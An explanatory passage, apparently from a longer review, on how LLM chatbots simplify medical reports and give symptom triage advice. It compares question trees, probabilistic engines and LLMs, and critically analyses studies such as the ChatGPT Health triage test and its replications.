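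The test was also narrow. The chatbot received the patient's age and sex but no medical history, so the reviewers were mostly checking whether it had read the report properly. In the creatinine example, that would cover the first two rows of the table. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes reading a report, but it would still have no information about the patient's medication unless someone provided it.

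D'Urso and colleagues also surveyed 70 people about the explanations in December 2024, and 90% gave a score of 4 or 5 out of 5. In their comments, 92% mentioned better understanding and 78% less anxiety. The survey measured satisfaction but did not test whether anyone could correctly say what their results meant, so a clear but wrong explanation might have scored just as well. More worryingly, 7% indicated that they might rely on the chatbot's explanation in future without consulting a doctor.

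The model can also suggest questions for the patient to ask at an appointment. This partly avoids the problem of missing information, because the doctor gives the answer. In a 2026 study, He and colleagues had GPT-4o and a small version of Llama 3.2 generate 486 questions from the laboratory results, diagnoses and medications of nine patients with chronic conditions such as diabetes and kidney disease. Three family physicians rated the questions over three rounds, and the researchers changed the models' instructions after each round.

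By the final round, the physicians had few criticisms of the wording, but they disagreed about the content. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average ratings of how appropriate the questions were for primary care ranged from 3.02 to 4.67 for GPT-4o and from 3.37 to 4.82 for Llama, which had generated only 60 questions. The researchers also showed 30 of GPT-4o's questions to 134 adults, using invented patients. On average, the adults rated 25 questions at least 3.5 out of 5 for being understandable, but only 19 that highly for usefulness.

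The researchers concluded that a clinician should still review the questions before patients see them. They did not study patients' appointments, so their results can't show whether the lists improve conversations with doctors.

### Scans

A radiologist has already interpreted the images by the time a patient reads a scan report. The chatbot therefore has to simplify the radiologist's text without changing how serious it sounds.

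A hypothetical report on a 70-year-old's brain scan reads, "No acute abnormality. Mild chronic small vessel ischaemic change." The second sentence describes small areas of wear in the brain that are common at that age, though high blood pressure and smoking make them more likely. Telling the patient "your brain has been damaged by a lack of blood" would exaggerate the finding, and "your scan was normal" would omit it. A readability formula wouldn't detect either problem, because both explanations are easy to read.

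Mass General Brigham's *Using AI to Simplify Neuroradiology Reports Without Losing Accuracy* describes the largest study here, in which researchers asked GPT-4o to rewrite 500 reports on brain MRIs, spine MRIs and head CTs at a middle-school reading level and to translate some of them into Spanish. Two neuroradiologists independently checked for omissions, invented findings and imprecise wording, and certified medical interpreters assessed the translations.

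The new versions were easier to read and had a more neutral, less frightening tone. Mass General Brigham describes the rate of clinically relevant errors as low but gives no number. "Low" could mean one serious error in 100 reports or one in 10,000, which for a hospital that sends out 50,000 reports a year is the difference between 500 serious errors and five.

The interpreters, who did not know which translations came from GPT-4o, found no significant difference between its Spanish translations and those of human experts. The result is encouraging for patients who now get their reports only in English. It doesn't prove that the translations are equally good, because a study can miss a real difference if it compares too few of them. The study, published in *Scientific Reports* in May 2026, still recommends that clinicians check the output.

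The neuroradiology study relied on experts, but researchers in Colorado asked patients about ChatGPT's summaries of 30 radiology reports. In 108 of 118 valid responses (92%), patients said the summary had clarified details of the original. This evidence is weaker than it looks because all 118 responses came from four patients, so one who was easily pleased could account for about a quarter of them.

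The results also reflect patients' own impressions of the summaries. A summary can clarify a detail but mislead the patient about how much it matters. Honce, who worked on the study, told KFF Health News that ChatGPT sometimes overemphasised or underemphasised findings. A few responses indicated that the patient was more confused after reading the summary.

### Discharge summaries and intensive-care notes

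The best evidence that LLMs can improve understanding comes from research on discharge summaries, which hospitals write when a patient leaves. In a study in *NEJM AI*, Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to rewrite four summaries in plain language. They covered heart failure, pneumonia, stroke and a dangerous complication of diabetes. According to 2 Minute Medicine, each participant read two summaries in the original and two in the plain version, assigned at random. Participants then rated their own understanding and answered four multiple-choice questions.

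The plain versions raised scores on the four multiple-choice questions by 1.2 points (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.26), a large improvement. Participants also rated their own understanding and confidence higher. The gains were greatest among Black and Hispanic participants and those who reported knowing less about health. These groups may find an ordinary discharge summary hardest to use.

However, only 553 of the 1,039 people who enrolled finished the study. Those who dropped out were more likely to be Black and to have no bachelor's degree, so those who finished may not represent the groups that seemed to benefit most. The researchers had also chosen the instructions to GPT-4 that produced the most readable and complete versions, so a patient who types "explain this" into a chatbot may get a worse one. The participants were reading about someone else's illness, probably with more patience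 than a person who has just come home from hospital.

Understanding a text better is useful only if the text is correct. A reader could correctly answer every question about a plain-language summary even if the summary had left out a drug. Researchers therefore need to check both the reader's understanding and the accuracy of the text, which often requires different people.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework*, Han evaluated summaries that GPT-4o mini wrote in July 2025 from notes on 50 children in a heart intensive-care unit. The summaries described what had changed from one day to the next. Eight paediatric cardiologists and ten parents of children with heart disease rated them on scales from 1 to 4. Two cardiologists and two parents read each summary alongside the original notes.

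| Question | Raters | Average score out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Would it help to receive this while your child was in hospital? | Parents | 3.26 |
| Is it easy to read? | Parents | 3.36 |
| Would it help a patient's family? | Cardiologists | 2.97 |
| Is it accurate? | Cardiologists | 3.19 |
| Does it include all key information? | Cardiologists | 3.04 |
| Is it usable without revision? | Cardiologists | 2.96 |

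The parents found the summaries significantly more helpful than the cardiologists expected families to (p = 0.007). Han argues that researchers who leave parents out of such studies may underestimate the summaries' value. Han may be right, but none of these parents had a medical background, so they would have had difficulty noticing if a summary left out a complication. The cardiologists' average scores suggest that at least some summaries needed changes, but don't show how many were unsafe.

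Parents also found the text easy to read, even though it was at a grade 10.6 level, well above the target of grade 6 to 8 set in the instructions. Parents who have spent weeks around heart specialists may already know the vocabulary. The notes were about other people's children, so the study could not show how a frightened parent would read a summary about their own child.

The instructions required the model to describe changes between the two days, which created a further risk. Han warns that this could lead the model to report a change that had not happened if the patient were more stable. Han did not see this in the intensive-care patients, whose condition changes often.

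### Google's personal health agent

*The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Xu and Heydari, 2025) describes a Google research prototype that combines data from wearable devices, such as watches, with other health data, such as blood tests. A coordinating program passes the user's question to three components, all running on Gemini. One analyses this data, another looks up medical knowledge and the third coaches the user towards a goal such as better sleep.

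In Google's 2025 tests, the medical component wrote health summaries for 30 people from their laboratory reports, wearable data and questionnaires. Five doctors, who didn't know which system had written each summary, compared these with summaries from Gemini 2.0 Pro alone. They judged the component's summaries comprehensive in 96.4% of ratings, against 64.2% for Gemini's. The component was also better at picking out clinically significant findings (96.4% against 73.8%).

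Although the doctors strongly preferred the agent's summaries overall, they did not rate them as more accurate. They judged the agent's summaries factually accurate 72.7% of the time, compared with 75.0% for Gemini alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

A study of Google's health AI agent appeared in *Nature* in October 2026. *Google’s health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026) reports that the agent outperformed Gemini on personal health tasks but showed safety gaps in 17% of summaries. A safety gap could be anything from a missing reminder to see a doctor to advice that would injure someone, so the percentage doesn't measure how serious the gaps were or how many users would be harmed. If the study counted 30 summaries, as the 2025 tests did, 17% would be five summaries, and with a sample that small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about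 6% to 35%.

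## How does a chatbot turn symptoms into possible causes and advice?

Older symptom checkers follow a fixed tree of questions or calculate how likely each disease is. An LLM chatbot normally writes its next question or its advice as ordinary text instead. This makes it easier to talk to, but it may give an answer before it has asked enough questions. In tests, LLMs have also made poor use of what patients say later in a conversation. Some developers combine these designs, with mixed results so far.

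### Fixed question trees

In a question tree, each answer leads to another question or to a piece of advice. The first question in a tree for chest pain might be whether the person has crushing pain now. If so, the advice is to call an ambulance. Otherwise the next question is about breathlessness, and further questions can lead to less urgent advice, such as seeing a pharmacist or self-care. Clinicians write every branch in advance, so two people who give the same answers get the same advice.

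England's 111 service uses a very large tree of this kind. NHS Pathways' *How it works* describes linked series of questions that start with threats to life, so the NHS tells users of the 111 website that the more questions they get, the less serious their problem is likely to be. The website covers about 120 topics and tells people what help they need, but doesn't give a diagnosis. The same system supports over 15 million calls a year, according to the Royal College of General Practitioners' *NHS pathways national clinical governance group*. On these calls, trained call handlers who are not clinicians ask the questions.

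A doctor can check a decision tree by reading every route through it, but the design is rigid. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, too many for anyone to write separate advice for each. Three mildly worrying answers may together suggest something serious, but the advice will reflect that only if the tree's designers anticipated the combination. The user also has to start in the right place, which is difficult for someone who has both chest pain and a fever.

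### Engines that calculate probabilities

A probabilistic engine stores estimates of how common each disease is and how often it causes each symptom. Razzaki, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors*, describe one built by Babylon Health, where several of them worked. Babylon took disease frequencies from epidemiological data where it could, and asked doctors to estimate how often each disease causes each symptom.

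In this example with invented numbers, 1,000 people contact a service and 20 of them (2%) have a serious condition. A symptom occurs in 80% of people with the condition, or 16 of the 20, and in 10% of people without the condition, or 98 of the other 980. Of the 114 people with the symptom, 16 (14%) have the condition.

The engine can get the same result faster with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a finding is in people with the condition than in people without it. Here it is 80% ÷ 10% = 8. The engine converts the probability into odds, multiplies by the ratio and converts back. A second finding with a ratio of 3 then raises the probability again:

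| What the engine knows | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2 ÷ 98 = 0.020 | 2% |
| The person has the symptom | 0.020 × 8 = 0.163 | 14% |
| The person also has the second finding | 0.163 × 3 = 0.490 | 33% |

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the findings are independent, meaning that having one doesn't change the chance of having another, both among people with the condition and among people without it. Many symptoms are not independent. For example, anyone who coughs up phlegm has a cough, so an engine that counts the two as separate evidence will give them too much weight.

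### Choosing the next question

A good engine asks the question whose answer is likely to change the probabilities most. Suppose the person in the example has the first symptom, so the probability is 14%, and the engine can ask about one of three findings:

| Finding | How common with the condition / without it | Chance of a "yes" | Probability after "yes" | Probability after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
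| A | 60% / 20% | 26% | 33% | 8% |
| B | 50% / 45% | 46% | 15% | 13% |
| C | 5% / 0.1% | 0.8% | 89% | 13% |

A is the best symptom to ask about. Asking about B is almost useless because either answer would barely change the probability. A "yes" to C would leave little doubt, but fewer than one person in 100 would give that answer.

*Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) gives the general rule as q* = argmax I(D; A_q | H). The best question, q*, is the one whose answer, A_q, is expected to remove the most uncertainty about the diagnosis, D, given the conversation so far, H. Asking about A is expected to remove about four times as much uncertainty as asking about C.

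The result also depends on each disease's starting probability. *MedKGI* (2025) uses the same rule to choose questions for an LLM, but it bases these probabilities on how closely each disease matches the patient's symptoms in meaning, not on how common the disease is. A rare disease could therefore start with the same probability as a common one.

### Why triage needs a different calculation

Diagnosis means finding the most likely cause, but triage also has to take into account what happens if that answer is wrong. At 14%, the serious condition in the example is probably not the cause of the symptom, but the person may still need medical care.

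Suppose that missing the condition is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary emergency visit. If the probability of the condition is p, the expected harm is 50p from keeping the person at home and 1 − p from sending them to emergency care. Sending them is better when 50p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/51 (about 2%).

Everyone with the first symptom should therefore go, although six out of seven don't have the condition. If researchers later score the tool against the final diagnoses, they will count those six as over-triaged, even though its advice was right. A panel of doctors who saw only the same information might call the advice correct.

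The most useful question for diagnosis may not change the triage advice. Asking about A could lower the probability to 8%, but that is still well above 2%, so the advice would be the same. The engine could advise this person to stay at home only after a "no" that is about eight times as common in people without the condition as in people with it. If no question could produce such an answer, the engine should stop asking and send the person for care.

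The tool's advice depends as much on how bad a missed condition is judged to be, compared with an unnecessary visit, as on the medicine. If missing the condition were only ten times as bad, the threshold would be 1/11, or about 9%, and the tool would advise a person who answered "no" to A to stay home. At 200 times as bad, the threshold would be about 0.5%, and the tool would send the average person for a visit before asking any questions.

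Services rarely publish a ratio like this, but they have to make the same trade-off. During the covid pandemic, NHS Pathways sent an emergency ambulance to people whose blood oxygen, measured at home, was 92% or less, and asked further questions if it was 93% or 94%. Its designers were weighing the harm of not sending an ambulance to someone who needed one against the harm to other callers of sending too many.

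Babylon's engine explicitly calculated the expected harm of six courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance, by combining the likelihood of each disease with the harm it could cause under each action. It chose the action with the least expected harm, with a penalty for over-triage. Certain "red-flag" combinations of symptoms overrode this result and triggered a fixed action whatever the likely cause.

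### How an LLM asks and advises

An ordinary LLM chatbot writes its reply word by word, without a decision tree or a table of probabilities. The reply may be a question, a list of possible causes, advice to go to hospital, or all three. If it includes a figure such as "about a 14% chance", that number is usually generated in the same way as the words around it. A model that reasons before replying can calculate the probability, but it still has to get the frequencies from its training or from a search.

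An LLM has no stated threshold for sending someone to emergency care, so researchers have to infer from its advice across many cases how heavily it weighs a missed emergency against an unnecessary trip. LLMs also often give conditional advice, such as "call an ambulance if you have weakness on one side". This leaves the last step of triage to the user, who may not recognise the sign.

Developers can tell the model to ask questions in a set order, as in SymptomAI's organised interview or the interview stages of AMIE, a Google research system. But *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, MediQ, in which simply telling an LLM to ask questions could make its diagnoses worse.

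*Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy LLMs lose when they have to gather the information themselves. The researchers turned 1,000 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. Seven models each started with one sentence about the patient and could ask questions or request tests, up to a limit of 50. The same models diagnosed every case from the complete file.

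All seven models did worse in the consultations than with the complete file, by 24.8 to 36.5 percentage points. GPT-6 Luna gave a correct or partly correct diagnosis in 83.9% of cases with the complete file but only 47.4% when it had to ask for the information. The choice of questions mattered more than the number. Consultations that ended in a wrong diagnosis were no shorter than the others, and when Llama 4 Scout received the consultations conducted by GLM 5.3 Flash, the best interviewer, its accuracy rose from 23.6% to 48.0%.

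These losses may be larger than in everyday use. The journal publishes unusual cases, and the simulated patients only answered questions, whereas real patients often volunteer information.

LLMs also lack a consistent rule for when to stop asking questions. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave three models the same information about 50 invented patients, at four levels of completeness. Each model could name a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or pass the case to a clinician. In 137 of the 200 situations, the models did not all make the same choice. With three-quarters of the information, Gemini 3.7 Flash named a diagnosis in 92% of cases. Qwen 3.8 27B still asked for another fact in half the cases when it already had all the information.

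Yang and Wu then compared the facts Qwen requested with facts picked at random. Qwen named a diagnosis 68% of the time after receiving a requested fact, against 57% after a random one. However, 65% of the diagnoses it named after a requested fact were correct, compared with 67% after a random fact. The requested facts may have made Qwen more likely to name a diagnosis, but there is no sign that they made its diagnoses more reliable.

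### When later answers don't change the advice

*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether LLMs change their urgency ratings as a conversation goes on. The researchers used 425 emergency department records to generate conversations between a nurse and a patient. Six models rated the patient's urgency at five points in each conversation: after the first four turns, which contain the main complaint, and then after 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the rest. The ratings used the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

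The researchers scored agreement with the correct level. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and large errors lower the score more than small ones. For comparison, the models also rated the original written records.

| Model | Written record | First four turns | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
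| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

None of the models clearly improved after the first four turns, and the two Qwen models got significantly worse. Deleting later parts of the conversation made almost no difference, while deleting the opening complaint generally lowered the scores. Step-by-step reasoning, which was switched off in the main test, didn't solve the problem.

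Claude and GPT-5.5 could pick out warning signs from the later turns when asked, so the models had not simply overlooked the later information. In a sound calculation like the one above, new evidence should on average raise the probability of the right answer. But in the four models whose internal probabilities the researchers could read, the probability of the correct level typically fell to between a half and a sixth of its earlier value by the end of the conversation.

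The conversations contained enough information. In a further test on 50 of them, three clinicians and the six models could choose when to commit to a level. The clinicians tended to wait and scored 0.89 to 0.94. Most of the models committed by the halfway point, and the best, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.30.

When the researchers moved the complaint to the end of the conversation, the final scores returned to about the same level. The models therefore seem to rely on what the complaint says, wherever it appears. This differs slightly from the usual meaning of "anchoring", which is giving too much weight to whatever comes first. The models were also given finished conversations, so the study didn't test whether they would have asked better questions than the nurse. Scores were higher on a further 50 conversations written by clinicians, but there was again no clear gain from the later turns.

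### Hybrid designs

A hybrid uses an LLM to understand and write ordinary language, and leaves the calculation or the urgency decision to a tree or a statistical model. TriageMD, a prototype that Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*, describe, uses 100 flowcharts from an American Medical Association guide. It works in four steps:

1. The patient gives their age, sex and main concern, and the software finds the ten flowcharts closest in meaning. An LLM picks one.
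2. A second LLM component rewords the flowchart's first question and puts it to the patient.
3. A third component decides whether the reply means yes or no. If the reply is unclear or off the subject, the system asks again.
4. A clear answer moves the patient to the next question, until the flowchart reaches its advice.

The LLM can't invent a course of action, and a clinician can later see which route the conversation took through the flowchart. If no flowchart fits, the system tells the patient to seek medical care.

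Liu and colleagues tested TriageMD, running on GPT-4o mini, with messages that other LLMs had written. It picked the right flowchart 84.66% of the time and handled 99.10% of replies acceptably. If errors are independent, a 0.9% error rate gives about a 9% chance of at least one mistake over ten replies. Picking the wrong flowchart is the bigger risk, since the system could follow it perfectly and still give the wrong advice. Real patients may also be harder to match to a flowchart, because the LLMs wrote the opening messages from the flowcharts' own descriptions.

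*ProbMedTOD* (Saley, Gurnani and colleagues, 2026) combines an LLM with a probabilistic engine for diagnosis, not triage. The LLM turns a phrase such as "can't catch my breath" into a medical term, the engine updates the probability of each disease, and the LLM uses the result to choose the next question. For a patient with a three-week cough who had begun coughing up blood, the engine estimated an 89% probability of tuberculosis, and the system asked about chills or fever. However, the engine's probabilities were generally too high, and an LLM had estimated the numbers used to calculate them.

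In tests on 882 simulated patients, the engine increased how often Qwen3 8B's first-choice diagnosis was correct from 37% to 48%. Qwen3 8B is a small model that a clinic could run on its own computers. The engine didn't help Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 70% alone and 67% with it. Saley and colleagues suggest that large models already do much of this reasoning implicitly.

Adding rules can also make triage worse. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) compared a prompted LLM with a version that added rules, using 10,030 emergency department cases. The version with rules under-triaged 29.8% of cases, compared with 13.1% for the LLM alone. In a separate test of 40 cases, each repeated 20 times, the version with rules gave each case the same urgency level every time, while the LLM alone sometimes changed its answer. Consistency makes a tool easier to check, but it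 also means that a patient who gets wrong advice will get the same advice on a second try.

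## How accurate is the advice when a chatbot is tested without a patient?

When given a complete written case, the best LLMs recommend an acceptable level of care roughly 75% to 85% of the time, and they over-triage more often than they under-triage. The widely reported figure of 52% under-triage for ChatGPT Health comes from only two medical scenarios. On the same cases, other models' rates ranged from 17% to 50%, depending on how researchers asked for the answer and scored it.

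### From symptom checkers to ChatGPT

The 2015 audit by Semigran and colleagues, which became the model for later tests, ran 45 vignettes through 23 symptom checkers. According to *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools*, 15 of the vignettes were emergencies, 15 needed non-emergency care and 15 needed only self-care. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, a follow-up five years later, reports that the tools in the 2015 audit gave the right triage advice 57% of the time, put the right diagnosis first 34% of the time and tended to be overcautious. Semigran's group also compared the tools with physicians. *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* reports that the physicians put the right diagnosis first in 72.1% of cases and among their first three in 84.3%, while the tools had it among their first three in 51.2%.

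LLMs seem to do better at triage, although the vignettes differ between studies. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave 45 vignettes to 22 ChatGPT models, ten times each, and asked them to choose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. The best model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time, and newer models were no better overall. In an earlier version of the study with 16 models, *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice*, o1-mini scored 78%, so a difference of a few points between two models means little.

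The earlier version also found that asking a model several times and taking its least urgent answer raised accuracy by four points. This works because most errors overstate the urgency, but it would be dangerous in emergencies. If a model recognises an emergency 95% of the time, its errors are independent and it is asked ten times, all ten answers will be right only 60% of the time, and one wrong answer is enough to keep the person away from hospital.

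In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, 88% of the models' errors were overly urgent advice. With a plain prompt, the models recognised both of the study's emergencies every time, but they recommended self-care in only 13.4% of the cases where it was enough. A prompt that imitated how experienced people recognise familiar situations raised this to 29.8%, but it also made the models miss an emergency 2% of the time. The test included only two emergencies, so these results don't show how often the models would miss other kinds.

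Making an LLM follow a detailed guideline can have a larger effect. *ALLMTS* (2026) describes a system in which an LLM picks one of the guidelines that telephone nurses use and answers the guideline's questions from a short intake note. The system was right 95% of the time, compared with 47% for an LLM asked directly. On 50 scenarios that five nurses also assessed, it scored 98% and the nurses 94.4%, a difference of about two scenarios. Such a system has an advantage if the reference answers follow the same guidelines. It also needs someone to have already interviewed the caller and written the note. Adding rules doesn't always help. The ones that Heerschap and colleagues added to an LLM more than doubled its under-triage.

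### The test of ChatGPT Health

Two days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), they wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added objective data such as vital signs and laboratory results. They then varied the patient's race and gender, whether a friend or relative had played the symptoms down, and whether something such as a lack of insurance made it hard to get care. The resulting 60 vignettes had 16 variants each, which produced 960 responses.

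The prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, explain the situation in at most 150 words and choose one of four letters:

- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

If it would normally have asked a question, it still had to choose. Three of the study's physicians had set the correct level for each vignette, using published guidelines. Half the vignettes had a single correct level, and the other half accepted either of two neighbouring levels. These are the results for the first half, from the data that Ramaswamy and colleagues published with the paper:

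| Correct level | Scenarios | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health did well in the middle of the scale and badly at both ends. On the vignettes with two acceptable levels, 96% of its answers were acceptable, partly because these vignettes are easier to get right.

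The over-triage rate for people who could stay at home was 64.8% overall, but 34.4% when the chatbot had vital signs and test results and 95.3% when it didn't. Most people who ask a chatbot about a symptom don't have such results. However, "too urgent" could mean anything from an appointment in a few weeks to an ambulance. One of the four scenarios was a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, for whom 31 of the 32 answers counted as too urgent. Many doctors would not object if a chatbot told that person to book an appointment.

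ChatGPT Health's stated confidence did not help identify its mistakes. It averaged 79% when the answer was right and 76% when it was wrong, and this small gap disappeared when the researchers compared answers to the same vignette.

### Where the 52% comes from

Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that ChatGPT Health failed to send users to the emergency room in 52% of the cases that needed it. That was 33 of 64 responses, all from two scenarios, each tested in two versions with 16 variants per version.

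The first patient is a 36-year-old with asthma who has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used an inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with objective data, the patient can blow out air at only about 60% of their personal best, and the carbon dioxide in their blood is slightly high. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast, which lowers their carbon dioxide, so a high level can be a sign of exhaustion. ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 28 of 32 responses. It often mentioned that the patient could still speak in full sentences, and in one response it called the attack "unstable" but still made the same recommendation.

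The second is a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes and early diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. Only 5 of the 32 responses for this case were not urgent enough, all of them in the version with laboratory results. In some of these, ChatGPT Health named the condition correctly but did not treat it as an emergency.

During peer review, one reviewer questioned whether so few vignettes could support such a strong claim about emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues responded by testing four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 would lower the under-triage rate to 33 of 192, or 17%. The combined rate is no better than the original as an estimate of how often the product misses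 emergencies, because both depend on which scenarios the researchers chose. The extra tests took place on 27 January, more than two weeks after the main ones, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

The reviewer also pointed out that the 16 variants had little effect on the answers, so the study had not really tested ChatGPT Health 960 times. Repeating a vignette with a different race or gender shows whether those details matter, but it adds very little information about how the product handles emergencies in general.

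Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT Health recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger depends on how the illness is developing. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, told OPB (*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026) that it often overestimated or underestimated how long a patient could wait. This plausibly explains the asthma answers but fits the diabetes scenario less well, because 27 of those 32 answers were right.

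### When a relative plays symptoms down

The study's other well-known result is that ChatGPT Health's advice was more likely to change when a friend or relative had played the symptoms down (odds ratio 11.7). This result applies only to the vignettes with two acceptable levels. With the reassurance, 32 of 240 responses (13.3%) differed from the answer to the basic version of the vignette, compared with 8 of 240 (3.3%) without it.

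The simple odds ratio from these counts is (32 ÷ 208) ÷ (8 ÷ 232), or about 4.5. The published ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6) comes from a statistical model that compares responses within each case, which gives a larger ratio when the answers to most cases never change and the answers to a few change often. In absolute terms, the reassurance changed about one answer in ten.

The ratio also counts changes in both directions. Of the 40 changed answers, 21 were less urgent and 19 were more urgent. Only 3 of the 480 responses to these vignettes fell below the lowest acceptable level. In vignettes where the one correct answer was to see a doctor within 48 hours or get more urgent care, under-triage was 13.4% with the reassurance and 17.9% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

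The study found no significant effect of race or gender, but it was too small to rule one out. The odds of under-triage for Black patients could have been anywhere from half to 7.5 times the odds for white patients.

### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI argued that the test did not reflect how people use ChatGPT Health. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that the product is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that OpenAI was still improving it before a wider release.

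The journal's reviewers had raised a similar objection, and one suggested letting the model answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that requiring the model to answer with a letter makes the results reproducible and avoids subjective interpretation. They also said they had not tested other wordings of the prompt. In their view, well-organised vignettes show the product at its best, so real users who give incomplete descriptions would probably get advice that is no safer.

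A clean vignette may not be easier for a chatbot than a messy conversation with a real user if the chatbot can ask questions only in the conversation. The user may leave out the most important symptom, but can also answer when the chatbot asks about it. Only an experiment can settle which is easier.

### What happened when other models took the test

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the 60 vignettes to six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used only the basic variant of each vignette, without the friend's reassurance or the obstacles to care. They did not retest ChatGPT Health because it was not available in Australia, where they work.

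On the exact original prompts, 81.8% of the six models' answers were acceptable, while ChatGPT Health had scored 80.0% on the same 60 prompts in the original data. On the four emergency vignettes, the six models under-triaged in 8 of 48 responses (16.7%), all for the asthma patient without objective data. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of these four basic prompts. The 8 of 48 should therefore be compared with 1 of 4 rather than 33 of 64, and four responses are too few to show that ChatGPT Health was any worse.

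The team had also run a smaller study with 17 scenarios of its own, which LLMs wrote under a physician's direction. In one experiment, five models received the same asthma case 25 times with a forced letter and 25 times with freedom to answer in their own words. The table shows how often they recommended emergency care:

| Model | Forced letter | Own words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
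| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Across all 17 scenarios, the models scored 63.6% with the exam-style prompt and 70.1% with ordinary patient messages. From the first column alone, a reader would conclude that Gemini 3.1 Pro can't recognise a severe asthma attack. An earlier version of the paper, which contained only this study, attributed the failures to the exam format.

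### Why the two experiments disagree

The larger replication gave the opposite result. The researchers had an LLM rewrite each of the 60 vignettes as a patient might, without adding or removing facts, and a physician checked the rewrites. They tested both wordings with and without requiring the answer to be a letter.

| Wording and type of answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
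|---|---|---|
| Original, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original, own words | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's, own words | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The overall score fell only when the models were given the patient's wording and also answered freely. The patient's wording did not lower the score when the models answered with a letter, and free answers made little overall difference with the original wording. In the emergencies, however, the models were scored as under-triaging much more often when they answered freely, with either wording.

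Fraile Navarro and colleagues give three reasons for the conflict with their first study. First, the cases were different. The diabetes patient in the first study had gone three days without insulin and was vomiting, which made the emergency more obvious. Second, the first study changed several things at once, including the instructions to the model. The third reason is the scoring, because a program can read a letter directly, but someone has to decide which letter a paragraph of advice corresponds to.

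The effect also varies between models. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on the same vignettes in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* When the vignettes used the patient's wording, Gemma 3 4B was about 17 points more accurate if it answered in its own words rather than with a letter, but the larger Gemma 3 12B was 10 points less accurate if it did so.

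The researchers also examined the models' internal activity. While a model processed the patient's story, its activity distinguished emergencies from other cases almost perfectly in both formats (an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00). This signal was weaker when the model chose a letter. The format therefore seems to matter mainly when the model turns the case into an answer. That result may not hold for the much larger models behind commercial chatbots.

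### Scoring prose on a four-point scale

Two LLMs, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, converted the free-text answers into letters. Their instructions were to score the main recommendation and ignore advice about what to do if things changed. In the emergencies, they scored half of the answers as C instead of D, and none lower than C.

Many of those answers recommended more urgent care than a C indicates. For the diabetes patient without test results, the models' typical answer was that it looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check their glucose and ketones now, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The scale has no level between "now" and "within 24–48 hours", so a judge has to score "today" as one or the other. A patient who followed this advice could be in hospital within the hour, but it would get the same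 score as advice to wait until the day after tomorrow.

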